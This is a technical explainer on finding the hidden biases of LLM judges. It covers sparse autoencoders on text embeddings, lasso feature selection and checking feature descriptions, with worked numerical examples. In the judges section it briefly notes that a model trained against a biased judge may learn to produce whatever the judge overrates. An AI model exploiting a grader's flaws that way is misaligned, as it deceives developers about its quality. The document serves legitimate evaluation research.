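# Finding biases of LLM judges by sparse regression on text-embedding features

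## The method in outline

An LLM judge is a large language model used to grade texts, most often the answers of other language models. Sparse regression on text-embedding features is a method for finding what such a judge rewards without starting from a list of suspected biases. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) assembled 27,734 prompts with two answers each and asked three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to pick the better answer in every pair. This produced a table of 27,734 rows for each model, with each row containing a prompt, answer A, answer B, and the letter the model chose.

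The method uses one of these tables to find which properties of an answer the judge favours. These might be headings and bullet points, a refusal of a delicate request, or something nobody has thought to look for. The method measures many properties of the answers at once, finds those associated with winning, and has another language model describe each one in words, instead of relying on an auditor to read a few hundred rows and guess.

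### Judges and the usual checks on them

An LLM judge outputs either a score for one text, such as 7 out of 10, or a pairwise verdict, which is a choice between two texts, A and B. Some judges are ordinary chat models prompted to write an evaluation, while others are fine-tuned to output a single number. Developers use both kinds to build benchmarks, filter training data, compare models and provide the reward in training. A judge's biases can do real damage in that last use, because the model in training may learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

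*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defined three biases of LLM judges: position bias (favouring an answer for its place in the order), verbosity bias (favouring long answers even when they are no better) and self-enhancement bias (favouring the judge's own output). *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three in judges that handle images as well as text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias differs between model families, so a correction tuned on one provider's judge may not suit another's. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, test for twelve types of bias, including favouring answers with citations, confident wording or attractive formatting.

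All of these checks begin with somebody naming the bias. The tester then builds texts that differ in the named respect and watches whether the verdict moves. That works well for the entries on the list and does nothing for the rest. None of the twelve types would lead an auditor to ask how a judge treats legal advice that urges the reader to call the police or file a lawsuit, yet this is one of the patterns that Wedgwood and colleagues report. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, make the same complaint about fixed lists, and suspect that the unlisted biases may matter more than the listed ones. (Their own remedy is different: a language model proposes new biases after studying the judge's mistakes.)

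### Four tools

The method puts together four pieces of standard machinery.

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a separate model computes from a whole text. All the main studies of this method use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns any text into 1,536 numbers. Two polite refusals of the same request should get similar vectors even if they share few words. The individual numbers mean little by themselves. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues explain in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that an embedding spreads each concept over many dimensions and that each dimension carries part of many concepts.

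A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that undoes some of this mixing by learning to rebuild a vector from a few active features out of a larger learned set. A feature's activation is its value on a given text. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an SAE trained on news headlines, in which one feature becomes active on "Sometimes Silence Is The Best Form Of Protest" and on other headlines about protest or dissent.

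Sparse regression predicts an outcome from many candidate features but excludes most of them from the formula. The usual version, the lasso, penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. In one variant of their method, Wedgwood and colleagues gave the lasso 128 features and kept the 32 that best predicted the judge's output.

The AUC measures how well a predictor ranks cases, as the probability that it gives a random positive case a higher prediction than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If an auditor draws one pair in which the judge chose A and another in which it chose B, a predictor with an AUC of 0.65 will give the first pair the higher chance of an "A" verdict about 65% of the time.

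### From verdicts to hypotheses

The method has five steps: embed, decompose, select, describe and check. The running example is a pair of answers to a slightly risky request, in which answer A complies and answer B refuses.

An embedding model converts each judged text into a vector. If the judge compared answers in pairs, the auditor subtracts answer B's vector from answer A's to get a single vector that represents how the two answers differ.

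The SAE then decomposes these vectors into features and returns a table of activations, with a row for each text or pair and a column for each feature. An SAE trained on differences (a difference SAE) has features with a direction. For example, a feature might be positive when A complies and B refuses, negative when B complies and A refuses, and zero when both comply. The main SAE of Wedgwood and colleagues has 32 features, of which about four are active on a typical pair.

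The steps so far deliberately leave out the judge's decisions, so that the same features can be used for several judges, or to compare judges with people.

The selection step introduces the judge's scores or verdicts and regresses them on the table of activations, using linear regression for scores and logistic regression for verdicts. It produces a short list of features, each with a coefficient whose sign shows whether the feature is associated with winning or losing. Auditors often include the difference in length in the regression too, because otherwise many of the selected features turn out to be proxies for length.

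A selected feature is only a column of numbers, so the auditor uses a language model to describe it. The auditor shows the model some texts or pairs on which the feature is strongly active, often with contrasting ones, and asks what sets them apart. For the feature in the example, Wedgwood and colleagues obtained the phrase "directly fulfills the user's potentially sensitive request instead of refusing to answer". The auditor then combines the phrase with the sign of the coefficient to form a hypothesis, a sentence naming a text property that is supposed to predict the judge's verdicts.

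To check a description, the auditor gives it to a language model along with texts that the describing model has not seen. The language model marks which texts have the property, using only the description, and the auditor compares these marks with the feature's activations. The agreement between them is the description's fidelity. The auditor can also test whether the marks predict the judge's verdicts, without using the activations.

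Checking the names against the activations matters because a plausible name can fail to describe its feature. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports an attempt to name twelve SAE features of short stories. The names sounded plausible (one was "alien-POV human-exceptionalism reveal"), but when a judge scored the stories against them, the scores' rank correlation with the activations was between 0 and 0.11 for eleven features and 0.24 for the other. The paper concludes only that the model that wrote the names failed to name the features, and leaves open whether better descriptions exist. That SAE worked on a model's internal activations rather than embeddings, but the naming step is much the same and carries a similar risk.

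The order of the steps can vary. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) learn a large set of features, select some of them, and describe only those. Wedgwood and colleagues, in their main analysis, learn just 32 features, describe them all, discard those with unfaithful descriptions, and then estimate the effect of each remaining feature on the verdicts. In both cases the expensive part is small, because only describing the features and checking the descriptions require a general-purpose language model. A run of the 2025 method, called HypotheSAEs, on 114,000 congressional speeches took about 18 minutes and cost $1.29.

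### The SAE reads the texts and not the judge

Most SAE research decomposes a language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each token as it processes a text. *SteerRM* (2026) does this with reward models, which are judges that output a number, to reduce their bias toward certain formats and styles. Such work requires access to the judge's internals.

The SAE decomposes embeddings of the judged texts, which are produced by a model other than the judge. The method needs only the judge's scores or verdicts, so an auditor can study a closed model through its public interface, as Wedgwood and colleagues did with gpt-5.1, claude-sonnet-4.5 and gemini-3-flash-preview. The judges can also be human, as they were when the method was first applied to preference data. Using embeddings may also make the features clearer. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical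 feature sub-structure* reports that SAEs on embeddings yield features of whole documents, with higher interpretability scores than SAEs on language-model activations. A related approach, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, does represent the texts with a language model's activations, but it also aims to describe the data.

The method does not explain how the judge arrives at a verdict, and it misses anything the embeddings leave out. The most important case is factual correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to encode, so both Wedgwood's group and the earlier study of human annotators removed prompts with an objectively correct answer before they began. The method also cannot detect position bias, because the order in which a judge saw two answers is not a property of either text. The auditor has to measure this bias separately.

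SAEs have recently lost favour after two large evaluations in which simple baselines beat them at detecting a given concept in a text, and prompting beat them at steering a model towards one. Peng and colleagues reply that the researcher supplies the concept in these tasks, whereas SAEs are good at listing concepts that nobody has supplied. An audit that starts without a list of suspected biases is a task of the second kind. They add that errors are easy to catch, because once a concept is put into words, anyone can annotate the texts for it directly. I accept this for false alarms but not for omissions, because no later step will reveal a property for which the SAE has no feature.

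### Predictive properties, preferences and biases

Suppose the method returns the hypothesis that a judge favours answers with headings. This could mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest reading is that headings are a predictive property, meaning that in this collection of pairs, knowing which answer has headings helps to guess the verdict. That can be true even if headings have no effect on the judge, provided that they tend to occur in answers that are better for other reasons. *Style over Substance* (2026) audits preference labels for descriptions of emotion. A predictor given only the length of each description and the system that wrote it scored 65.8 on the audit's main metric, while a fine-tuned text judge scored 66.5. The identity of the writer predicts the labels very well, but it doesn't explain why the labellers preferred some descriptions to others.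 Perhaps some systems write better descriptions, or share a manner that the labellers happened to like.

Calling a property a preference is a stronger claim than calling it predictive. The judge prefers headings if adding them to an answer, and changing nothing else, makes the judge more likely to choose it. Regression on existing pairs cannot establish this by itself, even with length held fixed, because it always leaves out some other property. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "preference" differently. It calls a property on which the two answers differ a "measurable preference" and one that predicts the label an "expressed preference". A footnote in the paper acknowledges that the properties may not affect anyone's choice, so an "expressed preference" is what this report calls a predictive property.

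A judge bias is a systematic effect on the verdict of a property that should not count, or should count less. Zhou and colleagues put the idea into a formula. Let $I$ be the instruction and $R_i$ the answers, $Q(I,R_i)$ the qualities of an answer that matter for the task, $Z_i$ its irrelevant attributes, and $C$ the surrounding context, such as a remark that most people prefer answer B. The judge's output is then

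$$s = f\big(\{Q(I,R_i)\},\ \{Z_i\},\ C\big).$$

Ideally $s$ would depend only on the $Q$ terms. The judge is biased if changes in $Z_i$ or $C$ shift $s$ systematically while the $Q$ terms stay fixed. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it cannot calculate the root has made an error about $Q$, which is not bias and needs a different fix.

The user of the formula must decide what belongs in $Q$ and what in $Z$. This is the hard part, and regression cannot settle it. For example, Zhou and colleagues count a preference for specific details as a bias, but such details are much of what makes a three-day plan for Rome good.

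A difference between a judge's preferences and people's is a reason to look closer, but it also doesn't prove that the judge is biased, because sometimes the people are at fault. Movva and colleagues found that voters on LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tend to vote against refusals and often in favour of toxic content. If a judge favours refusals more than these voters do, the judge may be too cautious, or the voters may be wrong to reject them.

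### Where the method comes from

The first step towards the method came in 2024, when O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts to give better control over search. They had one language model label the features and another test the labels. A year later, HypotheSAEs added a target variable. Movva, Peng and their co-authors selected the features that predicted clicks on headlines, restaurant ratings or the party of a speaker in Congress, and treated the descriptions of those features as hypotheses. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, first circulated in 2025, moved from single texts to differences between two answers, with human choices as the target. In February 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of LLM judges. Because one judge can evaluate every dataset, they could train a single SAE on several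 datasets together, whereas the study of human feedback had trained one for each. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets the researcher name other variables to take into account when selecting features.

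## Turning judged texts into sparse features

The table of activations limits what an audit can find, because the later steps only choose among its columns.

### The encoder and the decoder

Let $e$ be the embedding of a text, with 1,536 numbers in all the main studies. An SAE with $M$ features has an encoder, which computes an activation for every feature, and a decoder, which rebuilds the embedding from the activations. In HypotheSAEs, Movva and colleagues define the two as

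$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ holds one feature's 1,536 weights, so multiplying by it gives a raw activation for each of the $M$ features. TopK keeps the $K$ largest and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative value to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction in the space of embeddings. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds the results. The $b$ terms are learned offsets. Movva and colleagues make $b_{pre}$ equal to $b_{dec}$ and start it near the middle of the training data, so the features describe how a text differs from a typical one.

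Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared reconstruction error over the whole dataset:

$$L = \lVert e - \hat e \rVert_2^2 .$$

Because the decoder can use only $K$ features for each text, training favours directions that help with many texts. These directions often correspond to properties that people can name. But the loss does not measure meaning, so the auditor has to describe the features later and check the descriptions.

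A feature that TopK never picks gets no training signal and stays useless. To revive such "dead" features, Movva and colleagues add a second term to the loss, with a weight of 1/32. Once TopK has passed over a feature for 256 training steps in a row, this term can train it to help reconstruct the error left by the active features.

### BatchTopK and Matryoshka prefixes

The SAEs in the preference studies differ from this basic design in two ways. Plain TopK gives every text exactly $K$ active features, regardless of how much there is to describe. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (WIMHF), by Movva and colleagues, instead uses BatchTopK, which keeps the $B \cdot K$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ examples and sets the rest to zero. With three examples and $K = 2$, it keeps six activations, which might be split four, two and none among the examples. After training there is no batch to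 rank, so the SAE applies a learned threshold that leaves about $K$ features active on average.

The other change is the Matryoshka loss, named after the Russian nesting dolls. It requires the first few features to give a decent reconstruction by themselves. WIMHF has 32 features and a prefix of 8, and its loss is

$$L = L_8 + L_{32},$$

where $L_q$ is the reconstruction error when the decoder uses only the first $q$ features. The first 8 features therefore tend to capture broad properties, and the other 24 add detail.

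A toy example shows both parts at work. Suppose that embeddings had three dimensions, and that an SAE had learned three features with these directions:

- $d_1 = (1,\ 0,\ 0)$, for complying with a risky request
- $d_2 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, for headings and lists
- $d_3 = (0,\ 0.8,\ -0.6)$, for an informal tone

Suppose the offsets are zero and the encoder's weights equal the directions. An answer with the embedding $(2,\ 0.68,\ 0.74)$ then has raw activations of 2, 1 and 0.1. If the SAE keeps only the two largest, the decoder computes $2d_1 + 1d_2 = (2,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, with a squared error of 0.01. Because the SAE drops the third activation, the table will show that this answer complies and has headings, but not that it is slightly informal.

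A Matryoshka prefix of one feature adds to the loss the error from rebuilding the answer with only the first feature. If $d_1$ comes first, the prefix gives $(2,\ 0,\ 0)$ with an error of 1.01, so the total loss is 1.02. If the headings feature comes first, the prefix gives $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ with an error of 4.01, so the total loss is 4.02. Training therefore moves the feature that accounts for most of the variation to the front.

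### Two ways to handle pairs

A difference SAE works on embeddings that have already been subtracted. The alternative is to encode each text separately and subtract the activations.

HypotheSAEs uses data from Upworthy, a website that had shown readers different headlines for the same article. Movva and colleagues train an SAE on single headlines, compute separate tables of activations for the A and B headlines, and subtract the B table from the A table. Each feature still has a plain meaning for a single text, so the same SAE could also be used for scores. Swapping A and B exactly flips the sign of every difference, because $z_A - z_B$ becomes $z_B - z_A$.

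The drawback is that an SAE for single texts also has to describe what the two texts share. Two answers about a holiday in Rome may both use several of their active features on Italy, travel and budgets, which then cancel in the subtraction. A difference SAE receives $e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$, where much of the shared content has already cancelled, so its few active features can describe how the texts differ. WIMHF and Wedgwood and colleagues both use difference SAEs.

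The evidence for subtracting the embeddings first is indirect. When Movva and colleagues predicted human choices straight from embeddings, the difference $e_A - e_B$ worked better than the two embeddings side by side, so subtracting first does not seem to discard much that matters. In HypotheSAEs, moving from the embeddings to the full set of SAE activations reduced predictive power considerably on headlines, but hardly at all on restaurant reviews or congressional speeches. Movva and colleagues suspect that there were too few headlines to train on. Headlines were also the only paired data, and each pair shared an article, so the treatment of pairs may be part of the cause.

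### Signed activations, and what happens when A and B trade places

A difference SAE needs negative activations. With ReLU, a zero could mean that neither answer has the property or that B has more of it. Movva and colleagues found that ReLU versions learned redundant pairs of features, one for a concept in A and another for the same concept in B. They removed the ReLU so that one signed feature could cover both cases. BatchTopK must then select activations by absolute value, because ranking them by signed value would discard almost every negative one.

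It would be natural to assume that swapping the answers just reverses the signs, but an encoder with offsets does not guarantee this. Collect the offsets into one vector, $c = b_{enc} - W_{enc} b_{pre}$, so that the raw activations are $u(e_\Delta) = W_{enc} e_\Delta + c$. Swapping A and B replaces $e_\Delta$ with $-e_\Delta$, and

$$u(-e_\Delta) = -W_{enc} e_\Delta + c = -u(e_\Delta) + 2c .$$

Swapping the answers exactly negates the activations only if $c$ is zero. If a feature's offset is 0.1 and its raw activation is 0.9, the activation after the swap is −0.7, not −0.9. With a threshold of 0.8 for staying active, the feature is active in one order and inactive in the other, even though the answers haven't changed.

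In practice the offset is probably small. Both studies assign the answers to A and B at random, so every difference vector is as likely as its negative, and training has no reason to prefer one sign. An auditor who wants a guarantee can encode each pair in both orders and use

$$\tilde z(e_\Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(e_\Delta) - z(-e_\Delta)\big],$$

which changes sign under a swap by construction. This costs next to nothing, because the second encoding needs no new embedding.

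### How many features

The SAEs in these studies vary a great deal in size.

| Study and data | What the SAE encodes | Features ($M$) | Active ($K$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs, headlines | single headlines | 256, plus a second SAE with 32 | 8 and 4 |
| HypotheSAEs, restaurant reviews | single reviews | 1,024 | 32 |
| HypotheSAEs, congressional speeches | speech excerpts | 4,096 | 32 |
| WIMHF, each of seven datasets | differences between answers | 32 | 4 |
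| Wedgwood and colleagues, main SAE | differences between answers | 32 | 4 |

$M$ limits how many properties the SAE can learn across the dataset, and $K$ limits how many it can use for one example. In Movva and colleagues' example of restaurant reviews, an SAE with 16 features, 4 of them active per review, might have one feature for mentions of price. With 32 features, it might have separate ones for high and low prices. With 8 active, it might also represent minor details such as the number of exclamation marks. For each dataset, they chose the $M$ and $K$ whose features best predicted the outcome on validation data after the lasso had selected a fixed number of them. On headlines, they combined the activations of a large and a small SAE to get both fine and coarse features.

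WIMHF uses far fewer features because two answers to the same prompt differ in only a few ways. SAEs that decompose a language model's hidden states often have tens of thousands of features, but they have to cover whatever can occur in a huge body of text. Movva and colleagues tested sizes from 16 to 128 and looked for features that had faithful descriptions and did not duplicate one another. Such features made up 39.3% of the total at $M = 32$ and 29.2% at $M = 128$, while the prediction of human choices did not improve. (Elsewhere the paper counts 18 good features out of 32 on average, which is 56%, so the percentages are more useful as a trend than as absolute figures.)

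A larger SAE can produce more distinct features even if a smaller percentage of its features are distinct. On Community Alignment, a dataset in which people compared answers to questions about values and everyday choices, the SAE with 32 features gave 24 distinct ones and the SAE with 128 gave 72. For a summary of what people like, 24 may be enough. An auditor looking for unsuspected biases has more reason to use the larger SAE, because redundant features only add some checking, while a bias with no matching feature goes unnoticed.

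Wedgwood and colleagues copied the WIMHF design for their main analysis, including the prefix of 8. They also tried a larger SAE with 128 features, from which the lasso chose 32. Depending on the judge, between 7 and 17 of those 32 had faithful descriptions, compared with 18 of 32 in the small SAE. The larger SAE predicted the verdicts only slightly better. These results support the small SAE as a source of readable features, but they don't show whether the larger one contained further biases, because the lasso kept only a quarter of its features and didn't select them for readability.

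The SAE's advantage over simpler tools is clearer. Principal component analysis (PCA) also breaks vectors into a set of directions, ordered by how much variation each explains, but nearly every direction has a nonzero value on every example. Movva and colleagues described and checked PCA components and individual embedding dimensions in the same way as SAE features. On average, 19.6 of the SAE's 32 features had faithful descriptions, compared with 12.7 of the 32 embedding dimensions that varied most and 4.9 of 32 PCA components. Wedgwood and colleagues found 4 readable PCA components, compared with 18 SAE features. Sparsity evidently makes the features readable.

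### One SAE for each dataset, or one for all

Movva and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of their seven datasets, so each SAE could learn features distinctive to its dataset. But a feature for refusals in one dataset has no fixed counterpart in another, so the researchers could not simply compare coefficients across datasets. To test whether preferences carried over, they chose a dozen general descriptions and had a language model label 10,000 pairs in each dataset according to them.

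Wedgwood and colleagues trained their SAE jointly on Community Alignment, LMArena, and PRISM because the same judge evaluated all three datasets. PRISM consists of conversations about contested topics such as abortion and religion.

The argument is a good reason to pool the verdicts in one regression, but it is less relevant to the SAE, which never receives the verdicts. A joint SAE would work equally well for human choices, and Wedgwood and colleagues do estimate human preferences on their joint SAE's features. The advantage of a joint SAE is that every feature means the same thing in all three datasets.

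Its disadvantage is that 32 features now have to cover three kinds of contrast, so a property that is common in PRISM and rare elsewhere may not get its own feature. Movva and colleagues advise that more varied data may call for a larger $M$, but Wedgwood and colleagues kept it at 32. For specialized audits, a separate SAE seems the safer choice. Wedgwood and colleagues report separate sets of features for the two Reddit forums they studied, on legal and academic advice.

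### Borrowing a pretrained SAE

An auditor can also use an existing SAE instead of training one. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* runs each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and decomposes the hidden states from its 50th layer with a 65,536-feature SAE made by the company Goodfire. The SAE produces activations for every token, and the researchers keep each feature's highest activation in the text, which gives one vector per document. The reader doesn't have to be the judge or the model that wrote the texts.

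These features can capture how a text is written as well as what it is about. When the researchers searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a document about repetitive loops, while the SAE features returned one that repeated itself. On solutions to school mathematics problems, ordinary embeddings grouped the texts by subject, such as money or travel time. The SAE features, when restricted to those about step-by-step reasoning, grouped them by style of explanation. This is useful for finding biases because an LLM judge could easily favor one style of explanation.

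However, running a 70-billion-parameter model over every answer is much slower than computing an embedding, and Goodfire's interface limited texts to 2,048 tokens. The features also reflect the SAE's training data, here a million chatbot conversations, and retrieval worked best on similar material. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features came with descriptions, perhaps because Goodfire had removed many of the harmful ones. The missing descriptions are a problem for auditing, because how judges treat refusals and harmful requests is one of the main things to examine. And with 65,536 candidate features for some 27,000 verdicts, the regression would have far more chances to pick spurious features than it has with 32.

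### Properties that never vary

No SAE can recover a contrast that is missing from the data. If the two answers in every pair express the same values, whether secular or traditional, no analysis of the verdicts can show which values the judge prefers. In WIMHF's terms, this preference is not measurable.

Which features appear depends largely on how the answers were produced. Annotators in Community Alignment and PRISM received the same instruction, to start a conversation guided by their values. PRISM took its answers from 21 different language models, and its features mostly concern tone and whether the model engages with the question. The answers in Community Alignment came from a single model told to write four responses with diverse values, and the features concern content, such as whether an answer mentions the environment or gives practical steps. An auditor who used only PRISM would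 learn a lot about how a judge treats evasive answers but little about which content it favors, such as particular kinds of holiday.

An SAE with 32 features may also miss rare properties, because representing a contrast that appears in one pair in a thousand would barely reduce its reconstruction error. The rarest example that Movva and colleagues list occurs in 4% of its dataset. A bias may therefore be absent from the results only because the answers hardly ever differed in that respect. An auditor can describe the features before collecting any verdicts, and then add pairs that vary in whatever is missing.

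### Correctness and typography

"The square root of 36 is 6" and "The square root of 36 is 7" are almost the same text, so the difference between their embeddings is small, and there is no reason to expect its direction to represent correctness. But when a question has one right answer, correctness may decide most of the verdicts. The regression would then have to explain those verdicts with other features.

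To filter out such questions, Wedgwood and colleagues gave each exchange to a language model and asked whether the reply required a subjective judgment. Requests for advice, opinions or creative writing stayed in, while calculations, definitions and factual questions went out. Movva and colleagues used a similar filter and kept doubtful cases. (A line in their appendix has the filter removing the subjective rows, which contradicts the main text and is presumably a slip.)

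Because the filter restricts an audit to advice and opinion, the results may not apply to the mathematics, code and factual answers that many LLM judges grade. A judge may well prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and such an audit cannot detect that. The strength of a preference for headings, say, may also differ when the judge is marking a proof.

Embeddings may also miss fine typography. They do capture coarse formatting, since one of the features WIMHF found on LMArena is for headings, lists and bold text. It is less certain that they distinguish bold from italics, or one kind of dash from another, because embedding models mainly encode meaning. An auditor can count such details with a few lines of code and add them to the table as extra columns, as the studies already do with length.

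### The missing prompt

The features describe the answers and leave out the prompt, although the same property can be a virtue in reply to one request and a fault in reply to another. Movva and colleagues tested whether the prompt matters by predicting human choices from embeddings with and without it. Joining the prompt to the answers made little difference. Adding terms for the interaction between prompt and answer did slightly better, but the average gain in AUC was below 0.01. They suggest the prompt adds little because answers often reveal the request, as when one begins by mentioning a trip to Rome under $1,000.

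The prompt alone should add nothing, because both answers respond to the same prompt and their order is random, so no property of the prompt can favour A over B. The prompt can only change how much a difference between the answers matters, and the interaction terms capture this effect. They raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674 on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between replies, judged on helpfulness or harmlessness. Those choices depend heavily on whether the request deserved a refusal.

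The average result supports using the features for prediction more than for interpretation. On Community Alignment, annotators tended not to prefer answers that stressed environmental sustainability, although most placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Without the prompt, the regression assigns the feature one average effect whether or not sustainability is relevant, so an auditor could mistake a dislike of digressions for a dislike of environmentalism.

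### Whether the same features come back

SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose showed this for SAEs trained on language models' hidden states. If it also happens with embeddings, the biases an audit finds will depend partly on those starting weights.

Movva and colleagues trained two SAEs on HH-RLHF with different random seeds to check whether they would learn similar features. They matched each feature in one run to the feature in the other with the most similar description, and generally found a close counterpart. Rerunning the method with an open embedding model, a version of ModernBERT, also gave similar features.

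This test is lenient because it compares descriptions instead of directions or activations, and several features may share the same counterpart. Some of the published matches are also loose. For example, a feature for questioning the user's motives is paired with one for asking questions or expressing confusion instead of addressing the request, but a judge that penalizes suspicion of the user has a different bias from one that penalizes confusion.

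Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a stricter test and asked whether more data would help. They trained four types of SAE on the hidden states of three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. To count as matched, a feature had to pair one-to-one with a reference feature on both encoder weights and decoder direction. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that another run would find the same features.

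More data helps, but at 50 million tokens most features still had no strict match. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features of a smaller run approach those of a larger one as the data grow. The proof assumes that training comes close to the best possible solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order. If two different sets of features reconstruct the data equally well, adding data will not determine which set a run learns.

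These results may not carry over to small SAEs on embeddings. Wedgwood and colleagues had only 27,734 pairs but also only 32 features, or about 870 pairs per feature. The BatchTopK SAE that Ghosh and colleagues examine most closely has about 16,000 features, so it had around 300 tokens per feature at the smallest budget and 3,000 at 50 million tokens. The judge study falls between these two by this rough measure, though nobody has shown that the ratio is what matters.

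Other work suggests that the damage is limited. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and co-authors found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they fall into groups that recur from run to run. For example, two SAEs might both have features for evasive answers but divide them differently, one into refusals and vagueness, the other into refusals and counter-questions.

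In an audit, instability between SAE training runs mainly affects which hypotheses come up. If a hypothesis holds up when a language model marks whether new answers have the trait in question, it does not depend on the run that suggested it. An auditor can guard against instability by training several SAEs with different seeds, matching their features one to one by their activations on the same pairs, and noting which recur. A feature that appears in only one run may still point to a real bias, and a feature's absence from a single run is weak evidence that the judge lacks the corresponding bias. Even when the features are fixed, the regression can be unstable in which ones it selects.

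## Selecting features that predict a judge's scores with the lasso

The SAE gives the auditor a table of activations, and the next task is to find the few columns that are related to the judge's output. The simplest case is a judge that gives each text one score. Let $y$ be the list of scores for $n$ texts, and let $Z$ be the table, with its $M$ features as columns. The auditor first standardizes the scores and every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lasso then finds the coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_M$ that minimize

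$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - Z\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{M}|\beta_j| .$$

The first term is half the average squared error of the predicted scores. The second penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without standardizing, a feature whose activations are ten times smaller would incur ten times the penalty, because it would need a coefficient ten times larger to make the same predictions.

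### Why some coefficients are exactly zero

If the features are uncorrelated, the objective splits into a separate problem for each one. Let $c_j$ be the covariance of feature $j$ with the score. Apart from a constant, the feature's share of the objective is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\beta_j^2 - c_j\beta_j + \lambda|\beta_j| .$$

Suppose $c_j$ is positive. Raising $\beta_j$ slightly from zero improves the fit at a rate of $c_j$ and adds to the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$. If $c_j$ is smaller than $\lambda$, even the first small step makes the objective worse, and the best coefficient is exactly zero. If $c_j$ is larger, the coefficient should grow until the remaining benefit, $c_j - \beta_j$, has fallen to $\lambda$. Negative covariances work the same way in the other direction, so the solution is

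$$\hat\beta_j = \mathrm{sign}(c_j)\,\max(|c_j| - \lambda,\ 0) .$$

Ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients, does not produce these zeros. A squared penalty grows very slowly near zero, so a small enough step from zero toward $c_j$ improves the objective whenever $c_j \neq 0$. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\beta_j^2$, the solution is $c_j/(1+\lambda)$, which is zero only if $c_j$ is.

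Take four uncorrelated features with invented covariances:

| Feature | Covariance with the score | Lasso, λ = 0.15 | Ridge, λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| headings and lists | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| concrete examples | 0.12 | 0 | 0.10 |
| refusal | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| friendly greeting | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 |

The lasso leaves two features to describe, while ridge leaves all four. The judge may still respond to a property whose coefficient is zero. If $\lambda$ were 0.10, the coefficient for concrete examples would be 0.02 instead of zero.

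### Near-duplicate features

Real features are often correlated, and then the lasso's choice among them can be close to arbitrary. If we add a fifth feature to the example, for bold text, with a covariance of 0.29 with the score and a correlation of 0.95 with the headings-and-lists feature, the latter keeps its coefficient of 0.15. The covariance between bold text and the remaining error is then 0.29 − 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1475, just under $\lambda$, so the lasso gives bold text a coefficient of zero.

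In a different sample of texts, the covariance with the score might be 0.31 for bold text and still 0.30 for headings. Bold text then gets a coefficient of 0.16. The covariance between headings and the remaining part of the score is 0.30 − 0.95 × 0.16 = 0.148, which is also below $\lambda$, so the lasso drops headings even though their association with the score has not changed. With 1,000 texts, the standard error of the difference between the two covariances is about 0.01, so chance could easily produce either result.

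The choice between the two features hardly affects the predicted scores, because the features carry nearly the same information, but it matters more for an audit. A developer who reads that bold text goes with high scores might remove it from the training data and leave the headings. An auditor can reduce this risk by listing, next to each selected feature, any others whose activations closely track it, and by treating the group as a single finding until an experiment separates their effects.

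The lasso doesn't reliably remove duplicates either. When Movva and colleagues applied HypotheSAEs to restaurant reviews, 15 of the 20 hypotheses were significant on new reviews, and five of those were about staff or management. One was "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and another was about staff being rude or aggressive. The SAE had 1,024 features, enough to split one complaint into several versions. With 200,000 reviews, even a small difference between versions can outweigh the penalty.

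### How many features to ask for

Movva and colleagues choose the number of features in advance, then use binary search to find a $\lambda$ that leaves exactly that many nonzero coefficients. The search raises $\lambda$ when too many features remain and lowers it when too few do. In the four-feature example, two features remain at any $\lambda$ from 0.12 up to 0.20. (Their objective divides the squared error by $n$ instead of $2n$, so their $\lambda$ is twice the one used here.) They selected 20 features on each of their three real datasets.

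This number limits how many features the auditor has to describe and check. It is not evidence about the judge, because the search would return 20 features even for a judge that scored at random. In *HypotheSAEs*, the documentation of their software package, Movva, Peng and colleagues therefore recommend first fitting a ridge regression from the embeddings to the target and checking whether it predicts anything on held-out texts. If it does not, the features are unlikely to help.

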